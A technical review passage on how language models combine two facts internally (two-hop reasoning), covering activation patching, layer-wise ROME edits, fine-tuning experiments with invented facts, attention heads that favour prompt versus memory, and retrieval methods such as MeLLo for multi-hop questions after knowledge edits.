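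With so many attempts, some rescues could be luck. If each of 496 attempts had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer, about 39 percent of the questions would have at least one success. The attempts are not independent, since moving a state by one layer usually changes little, but the calculation shows how easily a question can count as rescued. Repeating the experiment with hidden states from unrelated questions would show how many rescues to expect by chance.

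The pairs of layers that worked are better evidence, because random disturbances would be unlikely to produce the same pattern. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches into the highest layers almost never helped, as expected if the model needs more layers to finish. At the end of the first description, the states that helped most came from lower layers, where the first hop takes place. At the last token, they came from upper layers and worked best when placed in low layers.

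Even so, correcting an answer with back-patching doesn't prove that the bridge entity formed too late. Back-patching helped most in Pythia 6.9B, where the bridge entity formed no later in failures than in successes. A second pass through the early layers can also strengthen a weak first hop. The researchers say back-patching is not yet a practical method and expect written reasoning to be far more effective.

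### Does it help to store a fact in another layer?

Choosing where a model stores a fact allows a more direct test of the account. A new first link should work best in an early layer, so that the model can still use its stored second link afterwards, while a new second link should work best in a late layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* reports a January 2026 test that used ROME to write edits into different layers of GPT-J.

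Moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain was a second-hop edit. A first-hop edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, so the tallest building's country becomes France. Worked examples before each question led the model to answer without writing out steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to a reworded question about the edited fact and to the two-hop question.

| Edited layers | First-hop edit, fact alone | First-hop edit, two hops | Second-hop edit, fact alone | Second-hop edit, two hops |
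|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5 and 20 | 95.4 | 27.5 | 60.7 | 6.4 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

As predicted, moving a single first-hop edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowers accuracy on the two-hop question from 28.3 to 3.3 percent, while moving a single second-hop edit between the same layers raises it from 3.9 to 10.0 percent.

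The model also often fails to recall late edits when the wording changes. This may be because ROME attaches the new fact to the subject's key vector, which varies more with wording in later layers. The keys for two wordings of the same request had an average cosine similarity (1 means they point in the same direction) of about 0.80 at layer 5 but only about 0.50 at layer 25.

Dividing each two-hop score by the score for the fact alone roughly corrects for this. From layer 5 to layer 20, the ratio falls from 31 to 10 percent for first-hop edits and rises from 5 to 36 percent for second-hop edits. The second-hop trend is much clearer after the correction. This is the most direct evidence discussed so far that layer order matters, because the researchers chose which layer to edit.

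Adding copies of the edit at other layers helped less than the account would suggest. One copy at layer 5 and another at layer 20 should suit both kinds of question, but the pair raised the average of the two two-hop scores only to 17.0 percent, from 16.1 percent with layer 5 alone. For second-hop edits, the pair did worse than layer 20 alone.

Six copies raised the average to 31.6 percent, but the whole gain came from second-hop edits. On first-hop edits, the model did worse with six copies than with a single copy at layer 5. The correct answer after a second-hop edit is the new object, and six copies make the model produce that object even where it is wrong. On CounterFact, the share of neighbouring facts for which the model still preferred the correct object fell from 76.3 to 17.0 percent. The score for fluent, unrepetitive text also fell by more than half. Some of the improvement therefore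 probably comes from the model repeating the new object rather than combining the two facts.

First-hop edits show the same tendency. In our example, the model would answer "Eiffel Tower" when the question asks for a country. Among questions the model would have answered correctly if the edited entity were removed from its possible answers, the unedited model gave that entity as its answer in 3.2 percent of cases. The figure was 29.8 percent with one edit at layer 5 and 55.8 percent with six copies.

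### Two facts that models could not combine

If layer order were the main obstacle, a model should be able to combine two new facts once they are in the right layers. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented facts, so the model could not have learned a direct link between the start and end of a chain in earlier training. They created 693 chains about fictional people. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

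The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, using 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

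The models recalled the single facts perfectly and combined them well when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy on the new questions was no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues give that accuracy as 0 percent in their conclusion.

Accuracy can miss partial success, such as a model giving the right city more probability without ranking it first. The researchers therefore also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer more probability. For the two open models, the loss on the correct cities was almost the same as on cities taken at random from other questions, so these models showed no sign of having started to connect the facts.

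To test layer order, researchers trained Llama 3 8B in three stages. The model first learned who was married to whom, with only layers 0 to 12 free to change. It then learned where the spouses were born, with only layers 12 to 24 free to change. Finally, it learned from the two-hop questions with all layers free to change. They ran all three stages twice to reduce forgetting.

This should have put the facts in the right order, but accuracy on the new two-hop questions did not improve, and the loss fell only slightly. Balesni and colleagues also point out that if models stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would already be in the right order. If order were the only problem, models should then answer about half of the questions, but they answered none.

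In another attempt, they used two versions of an extra training goal to make the model encode the bridge entity in the hidden state after layer 10, at the end of the words that describe it. The model learned to encode Hay for the training questions, but this did not carry over to other spouses, and the two-hop answers did not improve. This experiment is weak evidence on whether encoding the bridge entity early is sufficient, because the model did not reliably do so on the test questions.

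The researchers' explanation is that the bridge entity, here Hay, has to play two roles. When a model learns whom Russ married, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from "Hay" as a word in the text. The hidden state that leads a model to write "Hay" may not resemble the one that reading "Hay" produces, in which case it does not retrieve the second fact. Writing the name solves this because the model then reads it as a word in the text. The falling similarity between ROME's keys points to a related problem, since even two wordings that both name the subject can produce quite different keys.

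### One invented fact and one real one

The same kind of model could combine facts when the second one was real. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts that connect fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions about the real thing without naming it, such as who created her favourite language. To answer "Martin Odersky", the model must use a fact from its original training, that he created Scala.

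The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each and 63 types of two-hop question. The model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. It answered roughly 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. It would have scored about 65 percent if it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, so it combined them in around three out of ten of those cases. The results varied widely between types of entity.

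Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence that models can combine facts internally, because no shortcut could lead from a fictional person to the answer. That claim is slightly too strong for some of their facts. For example, they give Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a very common Finnish surname, so her name alone could lead a model to facts about Finland. Their facts about programming languages don't have this problem.

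This has the same structure as a first-hop premise, except that the new fact is in the weights and doesn't contradict an earlier one. The result is also close to what Shi found for new entities in the intermediate step, in models of about the same size.

It is less clear why a real second fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues consider whether models store fine-tuned facts differently from those learned in their original training, but note that this would not explain why one fact of each kind can work together. Another possibility, which fits their idea about the two roles, is that the model has learned to treat Scala as the same thing whether it is the answer to a question or the subject of one, because it appeared both ways in many training texts. Hay appeared only in a few dozen reworded questions. If this is right, success depends on how well the model knows the bridge entity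 and the second fact. The experiment cannot show whether an invented second fact would work with a real first one, because the invented fact always came first.

Llama 3 8B also answered some two-hop questions correctly when both invented facts were in the same training document. This isn't strong evidence of reasoning, because a model that sees Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to link Russ directly to Showing. Accuracy fell but remained above chance when facts about three other couples separated the two sentences, and it dropped to chance with ten other couples.

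The last condition involved no fine-tuning. The prompt contained both facts in random order, along with the facts about ten other couples, and the model again answered some questions correctly without writing any steps. Balesni and colleagues suggest this is easier because the model can use attention to find both facts in the prompt and doesn't have to retrieve anything from its MLPs.

### Replacing Texas with California

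The experiments described so far measured accuracy or looked for single entities. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) instead traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, arrives at one answer. The prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin".

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that consists of 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a recognizable concept. The researchers then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, and grouped features with similar meanings. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features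 for "capital", lead to features that make the model say "Austin".

A diagram of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by changing the real model's activity. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something else.

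In the most telling test, the researchers recorded which features represent California in a similar prompt about Oakland. Then, in the prompt about Dallas, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" although the prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so its answer must have depended on the state represented in the middle step. In effect, the researchers had placed a first-hop premise in the hidden states. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state also worked sometimes, but could require a stronger intervention.

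Lindsey and colleagues found a direct shortcut alongside the two hops. A single answer can therefore come partly from reasoning and partly from the shortcut, so a filter that sorts questions into one kind or the other may oversimplify.

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers tried, and they chose this example from those. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why attention moves information to the right place. But one clear case is enough to show that a commercial model can make both hops internally.

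### A common format for intermediate results

If the bridge entity has to be both an output and an input, a single format for both would help the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that newer Claude models have such a format. The researchers looked for the parts of a hidden state that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either next or later in the text.

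To find them, they measured how a small change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ affects the final hidden states at that token and all later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ the position of its effect. The researchers multiply a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final hidden state into scores for words. This gives a list of words that the state tends to make the model say. Because of the averaging, the list reflects the state's effect in general, not only in the current prompt. The researchers call the part of the hidden state that such words can describe the J-space.

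The words in this list can name something that appears in neither the prompt nor the output, such as a bridge entity. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and make simple inferences, but it had trouble with more complex internal reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Each of these could be the second hop from the bridge entity "France".

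This supports one part of the explanation by Balesni and colleagues but complicates another. They suspected that a hidden state suited to producing a word might be unsuited to looking up a further fact. In the J-space, a model uses the same representations to prepare to say a word and to reason further. Perhaps well-known entities such as France have this common format, while a name like Hay, which a model knows only from fine-tuning, does not. None of these experiments tests that directly.

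The J-space's limits also fit the idea that a hop can come too late. Its content is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it is replaced by the word the model is about to write. That leaves a middle range of layers where a model could form a bridge entity and use it. In LLaMA 3 8B, Biran and colleagues found both steps between about layers 9 and 14 of 32, though the methods and models differ too much for a close comparison.

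### How often do models succeed without written steps?

These mechanisms show that a model can combine two facts without writing the middle step, but not how often it does. Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 models from 2024 and early 2025 on questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset. They drew 1,500 questions for each model and counted only those where the model knew both facts separately. The models did better when they wrote out the steps, although the gap may shrink as models get larger. Without written steps, many models answered no questions correctly in most categories.

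The type of bridge entity seems to matter at least as much as the model. On SOCRATES, the best models Yang and colleagues tested did far better when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year. Layer order could explain this only if representations of years form in later layers than those of countries, or if models store facts about years in earlier layers. Alternatively, models may have had more training in going from a country to further facts about it than from a year to what happened in it.

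Balesni and colleagues left out reasoning models because experimenters cannot always stop them from working through the steps before they answer. The same is true of newer reasoning models.

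## What changes inside the model when one fact comes from the prompt?

When the prompt contains a counterfactual premise, attention can retrieve "Rome" from the text while the MLPs still supply "Paris". Researchers have mostly studied the simplest case of this conflict, where a prompt misstates a fact and then asks for that same fact.

### Heads that favour the prompt and heads that favour memory

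Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. A model can answer London from the prompt or Warsaw from memory. On 62,992 prompts of this kind, Pythia-1.4B gave the city from the prompt 26 percent of the time and the capital from memory 43 percent of the time.

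This model has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. The final hidden state is the sum of everything the layers have added, so the researchers could score each head's contribution separately. If head $h$ adds the vector $o_h$ at the last token, and the model scores the two cities with the vectors $u_{\text{London}}$ and $u_{\text{Warsaw}}$, the head's effect is

$$\Delta_h = u_{\text{London}} \cdot o_h - u_{\text{Warsaw}} \cdot o_h$$

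A head with a positive value favours the prompt's answer, and one with a negative value favours the stored answer. Yu and colleagues call these in-context heads and memory heads, respectively. They picked the most effective head of each kind, a memory head in layer 15 and an in-context head in layer 19, and multiplied each head's output by a constant.

With the memory head multiplied by −0.7, the model gave the prompt's city 86.2 percent of the time and the stored capital only 4 percent. This probably overstates how much the head matters in normal use, because a negative multiplier does more than switch the head off. It makes the head lower the probability of words it would normally raise. Shifting the model toward stored answers was harder, as strengthening the head raised them only from 43 to 50 percent.

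The head mostly promotes geographical words. When the researchers applied the same multipliers to CounterFact, which covers many other subjects, the model gave fewer answers of both kinds and more invalid ones.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 CounterFact items in the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The test included only facts that the model completed correctly without the premise. With the premise, the model gave the prompt's answer a higher probability than the true one in 96 percent of cases.

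Several attention heads in layers 7, 9 and 10 strongly promote "Google" by attending to that word in the premise and copying it. Two other heads, in layers 10 and 11, also attend mainly to "Google", but they lower its score, which favours "Apple". They do little to raise the score of "Apple" itself, which other parts of the model supply.

When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention that these two heads give to "Google" by five, the model preferred the stored answer in 50 percent of cases instead of 4 percent. The change affected two of the model's 33,264 attention values. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three values raised the share of stored answers from 30 to 50 percent. A head can therefore attend strongly to the premise and still make the model less likely to repeat it, so a map of attention weights doesn't show whether a model is using a premise.

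*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) also places the conflict in attention heads in later layers. It reports that removing one set of heads increased the use of memory by 44.0 percent, while removing another set increased the use of the prompt by 38.5 percent.

### Heads that switch roles

The labels suggest that each head has a fixed job. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this on Gemma by stating the same false capital in a single sentence or supporting it with a coherent paragraph of invented evidence. The table shows how removing one head changed the probability of the prompt's answer, in percentage points.

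| Removed head | One-sentence premise | Supporting paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

With a one-sentence premise, all four heads held the prompt's answer back. With a paragraph, two of them supported it. (Li and colleagues call these four "context heads", although by the definition of Yu and colleagues, a head whose removal helps the prompt's answer would be a memory head. The reversal is the same under either name.)

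Changes to several heads also interfered with one another. With the supporting paragraph, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the single most useful head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A likely reason is that later heads work on hidden states that earlier heads helped produce, so removing an early head changes what a later one does. Li and colleagues' method avoids some of this interference by running the model twice. It records the chosen heads' outputs in an unmodified first run and adds scaled copies of them in the second.

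Attention heads may be less specialized in newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found far less specialization among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

### What tips the balance

In September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the capitals experiment in *Memory vs. Context?* with 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They also tested five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or which language is official in a country. They gave every model plain text to continue and limited generated answers to ten tokens, so even the reasoning models had to answer more or less directly.

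Larger models gave the stored answer more often, partly because they have more facts stored. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not produce the author's name for any of the test books even without a false premise, so they had no stored answer to override when they repeated the premise. Training after the initial text prediction stage lowered the share of stored answers by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the Ministral-3 models trained to follow instructions.

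The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. After the false premise, Qwen3-14B never gave the stored capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format. When the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it preferred the stored capital 95.0 percent of the time. This shift may be sensible, since "Of course" suggests common knowledge, but it means that a score for one wording is weak evidence about the model in general.

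Irrelevant text between the premise and the question also had large effects. Pythia-2.8B gave the prompt's answer 93 percent of the time with 128 tokens about plant cells in between, compared with 29 percent without them. In one of the Ministral-3 models, the same text lowered that rate by 38.8 percentage points.

The most revealing change Fouilhé and colleagues made was to negate the premise. "The capital of Poland is not London" gives no reason to answer London. In Pythia-12B, the negation lowered the share of answers that matched the premise's city by 42 points. It made little difference in Pythia-160M, which therefore seems to repeat a city from the prompt almost regardless of the claim it appears in.

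### Why these results may not carry over

In all of these prompts, the last word of the premise is also the answer it supports, so a head that raises the score of "London" at the end of the prompt does all that is needed to answer from the premise. When the prompt places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and asks for the country, a head that raises the score of "Rome" causes an error, because the answer should be "Italy".

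The measurements have the same limitation. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the hidden state at the last token into word scores after every layer, and found that the prompt's answer and the stored answer separate clearly only in the second half of the network. The heads that Yu and colleagues and Ortu and colleagues identified lie about 60 to 90 percent of the way through their models. That is early enough to choose the next word but would be late for supplying a bridge entity, which Biran and colleagues found on average around layer 9 of 32 when LLaMA 3 8B combined two stored facts correctly.

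But a two-hop question might involve different heads. Earlier heads could copy information about Rome to the words that describe the city, and scores at the last token would not show this. Some heads reverse their effect when a paragraph replaces a single sentence, so there is little reason to assume that they keep their roles in a two-hop question.

### Rome has to arrive before the second lookup

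We can still work out what a model would have to do. Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The city where the Eiffel Tower stands is in the country of". The description of the city is complete at "stands", and the model predicts the country at the final "of". The claims that follow are predictions from the general account of how transformers recall facts, not experimental results.

At the word "stands", the hidden state can represent either Paris or Rome. The MLPs retrieve Paris from the tower's name, as they would without the premise, but attention can copy Rome from the earlier mention of the tower. The second lookup then retrieves the country of whichever city the hidden state represents at that point.

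| When Rome replaces Paris at "stands" | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Before the second lookup starts | Italy |
| While the lookup is under way | Italy or France, whichever is stronger |
| After the lookup has ended | France, or Rome if a late head copies it |

Shi estimated when the lookup starts. In a second-hop question that describes the bridge entity, he replaced the hidden state at the description's last token with the one the model forms when it reads the entity's name in "This is about [name]". In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this worked when he inserted the state in layers 2 to 10 and failed in late layers. The model kept reading from that position until about layer 24. If a premise works in the same way, a representation of Rome would have to be in place by around layer 10 and stay there for more than half of the network.

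Another route avoids the deadline. The model processes the word "Rome" in the premise from the first layer onwards, and the MLPs at that token may retrieve Italy along with other facts about the city. The last token could then fetch Italy directly from the premise, even through a late head. However, the premise comes before the question, so the MLPs can only retrieve what they would normally retrieve about Rome at that point. This route should therefore work well for a city's country and badly for less prominent facts, such as which football club plays there. If all premises had to go through "stands", I would expect a smaller difference between prominent and less prominent facts, because the model could look up the second fact after processing more of the question.

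The suppressing heads that Ortu and colleagues found could even help here. If they lower the score of "Rome" without affecting "Italy", they keep the model from copying "Rome", and removing them should make it answer "Rome" more often.

### Matching a recalled Paris to the premise

Suppose the prompt is "Paris is in Italy. The city where the Eiffel Tower stands is in the country of". The model must first recall that the tower is in Paris. An attention head must then use the recalled city to find "Paris" in the premise, and a head must copy the "Italy" paired with it.

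When the prompt supplies the second-hop fact, the model needs no MLP lookup after it recalls the bridge entity. If it recalls Paris only halfway through the network, attention heads in the remaining layers can still find the answer in the prompt and copy it. Delaying the recall of Paris by a few layers should therefore lower accuracy less than an equal delay for Rome does in the first-hop case, where an MLP lookup must still follow.

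The difficult step is matching the Paris that the model recalled, which is represented in the hidden state at "stands", to the Paris that it read in the premise. If the two representations differ too much, the head will not attend to the premise. Balesni and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch when models failed to combine two fine-tuned facts. The MLPs can still continue from Paris to France as usual, so the typical error should be the stale answer, "France". With a first-hop premise, the errors should include both "France" and "Rome".

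In second-hop premises, "Italy" is both the last word of the premise and the correct answer, so heads that suppress it would now hurt accuracy instead of helping. Removing those heads should raise accuracy, although part of the gain would come from the model simply copying the word.

First-hop premises should therefore be harder if the model runs out of layers, but second-hop premises should be harder if it has difficulty connecting a recalled entity with the same entity in the text, as Yamin and colleagues argue. The same model could show either pattern, depending on how well it has learned about the tower.

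These predictions assume that the hops happen one after the other. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes instead that a model recalls facts from several hops with some probability and later extracts an answer from them. On this view, back-patching helps because it makes the model more likely to recall the facts for later hops, and a wrong answer can mean that those facts were too weak. The tower's name might then activate Paris and France together while the premise activates Rome and Italy. The answer would depend on which pair is stronger, and the layer at which Rome appears would matter less.

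### When the premise comes after the question

A premise that follows the question cannot change the hidden states of the question's words. For example, if the state at "stands" encodes Paris, or already France, it will still do so after the model processes the premise.

This should make stale answers more common, because attention at the last token can still retrieve the old country. But the order also helps, because the model now reads "Rome" after the question. Attention can therefore bring to that token the information that the question is about a country, and the MLPs can retrieve the right fact about Rome. A second-hop premise could benefit too, since attention at the word "Paris" can retrieve an earlier state that already encodes Paris.

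It is hard to say which effect is larger. Feng and colleagues put the supplied facts after the question, and the facts helped Qwen models a great deal but Llama models almost not at all. Testing both orders on the same questions would show whether the order contributed to this difference.

### Two hops when both facts are in the prompt

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) traced a complete two-hop mechanism in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, but for chains in which the prompt supplies both facts. They trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on sequences of symbols. Each sequence contained five chains, in which A leads to B and B leads to C, and ended by repeating the first symbol of one chain. The model had to give that chain's last symbol. The symbols' roles changed from one sequence to the next, so the model could not memorize the answers.

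For roughly the first 400 training steps, the model learned only to pick out the symbols that end a chain, and guessed among them. After about 800 steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. By then, each layer had its own task:

1. In the first layer, each symbol that completes a link copies information from the symbol before it. B now carries a record of A, and C a record of B.
2. In the second layer, the final A finds the B that carries a record of A, and copies B.
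3. In the third layer, it uses B to find the C that carries a record of B, and copies C.

The researchers checked this in two ways. First, they skipped the MLPs, and accuracy hardly changed. Second, they built a simplified model with three adjustable numbers, one for each step. This model also improved abruptly but, as they had predicted, without an earlier phase of guessing.

They then gave Llama 2 7B similar chains in ordinary sentences, mostly with invented names for places and species. Adding one irrelevant chain halved the probability of the right answer, and the model gave the ends of both chains about the same probability. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with a single irrelevant chain, it also handled prompts with four. Guo and colleagues conclude that Llama moved from guessing to the three-step mechanism. The results are consistent with that, but another mechanism could also produce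 them, because in Llama they measured only answer probabilities and did not look for the bridge entity inside the model or change any hidden states.

The third step is close to what a second-hop premise requires, since the model holds the bridge entity and searches the text for it, although the small model had copied that entity from the prompt instead of recalling it. For a first-hop premise, only the first two steps apply. The prompt doesn't contain "Italy", so the third layer can't find it there, and an MLP has to supply the country. This may be why, as Balesni and colleagues suggested, models do better when they can use attention for both hops.

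Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, came closer to testing a conflict with real knowledge. Their Fakepedia dataset consists of invented paragraphs that contradict facts a model knows. In half of the dataset, the paragraph implies the false answer through an intermediate fact that is also false. The models chose between the false answer and the true one. Told to rely only on the text, Llama 2 13B chose the false answer 84 percent of the time when the text stated it more directly and 82 percent when the text implied it. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate fell from 61 to 7 percent.

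Monea and colleagues adapted causal tracing for Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 XL. They replaced the subject's tokens with meaningless ones, then restored hidden states in groups. Answers that followed the text depended on states spread across the model, whereas recalled answers depended on states in fewer places. A classifier using only these internal measurements distinguished the two kinds of answer with 92.8 percent accuracy, but this does not show which of the two hops went wrong.

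### The nearest test with one new fact and one stored fact

Shi combined a new first link with a stored second one, but the new fact was in the weights rather than the prompt. For 213 questions from *MQuAKE*, he replaced the hidden state of the bridge description with the state that the original model forms when it reads the new entity's name. In our example, the description "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" would receive the state for Rome.

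Before the replacement, the three fine-tuned models answered 21 to 28 percent of the questions correctly in the Qwen2.5 case, and somewhat similar shares in the others. After it, Qwen2.5 answered 54 to 55 percent correctly. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent, so the gain depended on which entity was inserted.

The results from models without fine-tuning are more relevant to premises. These models answered 57 to 68 percent of the questions correctly with the new entity's state in place, compared with 43 to 51 percent with their own stored facts. The second lookup therefore works on a counterfactual bridge entity, provided that the entity's hidden state looks as it would if the model had just read the name. Anthropic's experiment replacing Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggests this.

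After fine-tuning on a new fact, the hidden state for the bridge entity at layer 24 of Qwen2.5 was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38 percent of the questions, compared with 23 percent before the edit. Researchers have traced conflicts over a single fact, reasoning chains given entirely in the prompt, and new facts in the weights. But no known study patches or probes the bridge entity when a model must combine a counterfactual premise in the prompt with a fact it remembers.

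### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment needs an open model, direct answers, and questions for which the model can recall every stored fact involved. It also needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the fact under study, because swapping hidden states between two prompts shows where the model handles whatever differs between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about the Colosseum. Replacing that sentence's hidden states with those from a sentence about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while using states from an Italian version shows where it handles the language. For the tower, one premise could place it in Rome and the other in Madrid.

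The first step is to measure which city the model represents at "stands". Shi's distance works for this. With $e_l(x)$ as the state after layer $l$ when the model reads the name $x$ in a neutral sentence, it is

$$d_l(x) = \frac{\lVert h_l - e_l(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_l(x) \rVert^2}$$

If the premise replaces the bridge entity, $d_l(\text{Rome})$ should fall below $d_l(\text{Paris})$ before the second lookup starts. In the failures, the drop should happen later or not at all.

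A state can resemble Rome without the model using it, so the second step is to take the state at "stands" from the Madrid prompt and insert it at the same place in the Rome prompt, one layer at a time. If the answer changes from Italy to Spain, it depends on that state. The model processes "stands" before it reaches the part of the prompt that specifies what is being asked about the city, so the same state should also change the answers to questions about the city's river or mayor. If only the answer about the country changes, the state may encode Spain but not Madrid.

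A test of the direct route from the premise to the answer would keep the premise but reset the states of the question's words, in every layer, to those from a prompt with a neutral sentence of equal length. Only the last token could then read the premise. If the model still answers Italy, it can get the country from the premise without representing Rome at "stands". If it answers France, the premise normally affects the answer through the question's words.

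For a second-hop premise, a different replacement would distinguish reasoning from copying. With "Paris is in Italy" in the prompt, the researchers would replace the state at "stands" with one from "The city where Big Ben stands". The model should still answer "Italy" if it is copying, but "United Kingdom" if it uses the recalled city, because the premise about Paris no longer applies.

To avoid the weaknesses of the back-patching test, the researchers should report results for every layer and include states from unrelated prompts as a control. They could also measure the state at "stands" when comparing prompts with and without "Rome is in Italy". If that state represents Rome early and the model still needs the added fact, the problem is that the model has trouble recalling the fact, not that it identifies the bridge entity, Rome, too late.

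## Does writing out the steps solve the problem?

Writing out the steps should make the second hop easier. Once a model has written "Rome", it can start looking up the country at the first layer, so it no longer matters which layers store the two facts.

Writing out the steps does not help with the first hop. The model still has to use the premise instead of the stored fact to write "Rome" rather than "Paris", just as it does in a direct answer.

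Writing out the steps helped only modestly when the new facts came from edits to the model's weights. In *MQuAKE*, it raised GPT-J's accuracy on the counterfactual questions from 7.4 to 19.9 percent after edits with ROME and from 7.0 to 11.8 percent after edits with MEMIT. GPT-J could recall most of the new facts one at a time, so it presumably often failed to recall them in the middle of a chain of steps.

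### Looking up an edit at every step

MeLLo, the method that Zhong and colleagues proposed, leaves the weights alone and keeps the edits as sentences in a list outside the model. Four worked examples in the prompt show the model how to proceed:

1. The model writes the next sub-question.
2. It writes a tentative answer from memory.
3. A retrieval program finds the edit closest in meaning to the sub-question and adds it to the text.
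4. The model writes whether this edit contradicts its answer. If it does, the model takes the answer from the edit, and otherwise it keeps its own.
5. The model goes on to the next sub-question or gives the final answer.

For example, one question asks for the capital of the country of which Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen.

| Sub-question | Tentative answer | Nearest edit | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
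| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron | Jared Kushner |
| What is Jared Kushner's country of citizenship? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada | Canada |
| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital of the United States is Seattle | Ottawa |

The program always returns an edit, so the model must also reject any that don't apply. The edit about Seattle would mislead a model that had kept "United States" in the second row. "Ottawa" appears in none of the edits, so the model has to supply it from memory.

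With GPT-3.5, accuracy depended on how many questions' edits were in the list at once:

| Questions whose edits share the list | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program found every edit needed | 88.1% | 68.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Correct answer | 52.1% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 30.9% |

With one question's edits in the list, the program missed an edit for 11.9 percent of the questions. The model failed on at least another 36 percent even though the program had found every edit, so most errors came from the model's own steps. With the edits for 3,000 questions in the list, the program missed an edit for 40.3 percent, and the model failed on at least another 28.8 percent even though the program had found every edit. The two kinds of error overlap because the program searches with the sub-question the model wrote. If an earlier step names the wrong person, the next search looks for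 the wrong edit.

Zhong and colleagues also report that the model answered 73.1 percent of the questions for which the program found every edit. That figure does not fit the table, because 73.1 percent of 88.1 percent is 64.4 percent, well above the overall score of 52.1. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives MeLLo's score with GPT-3 as 68.7 percent, which fits that figure better. The 73.1 percent therefore probably dates from before the benchmark was corrected.

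MeLLo can also do much worse than a plain list of facts in the prompt. When Feng and colleagues tried both on their Wikidata questions, Qwen-3 with 8 billion weights answered 91.6 percent correctly with the list but only 27.8 percent with MeLLo, hardly more than without any added facts. A long procedure gives a small model many chances to make mistakes, and the model doesn't need to look facts up when the whole list fits in the prompt.

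### Right answers from wrong chains

*PokeMQA* moves the check for contradictions from the language model to two small classifiers trained to decide whether a sub-question asks for an edited fact. The language model only has to split the question and answer its parts. The paper scores the final answer and uses hop-wise accuracy to score the reasoning chain.

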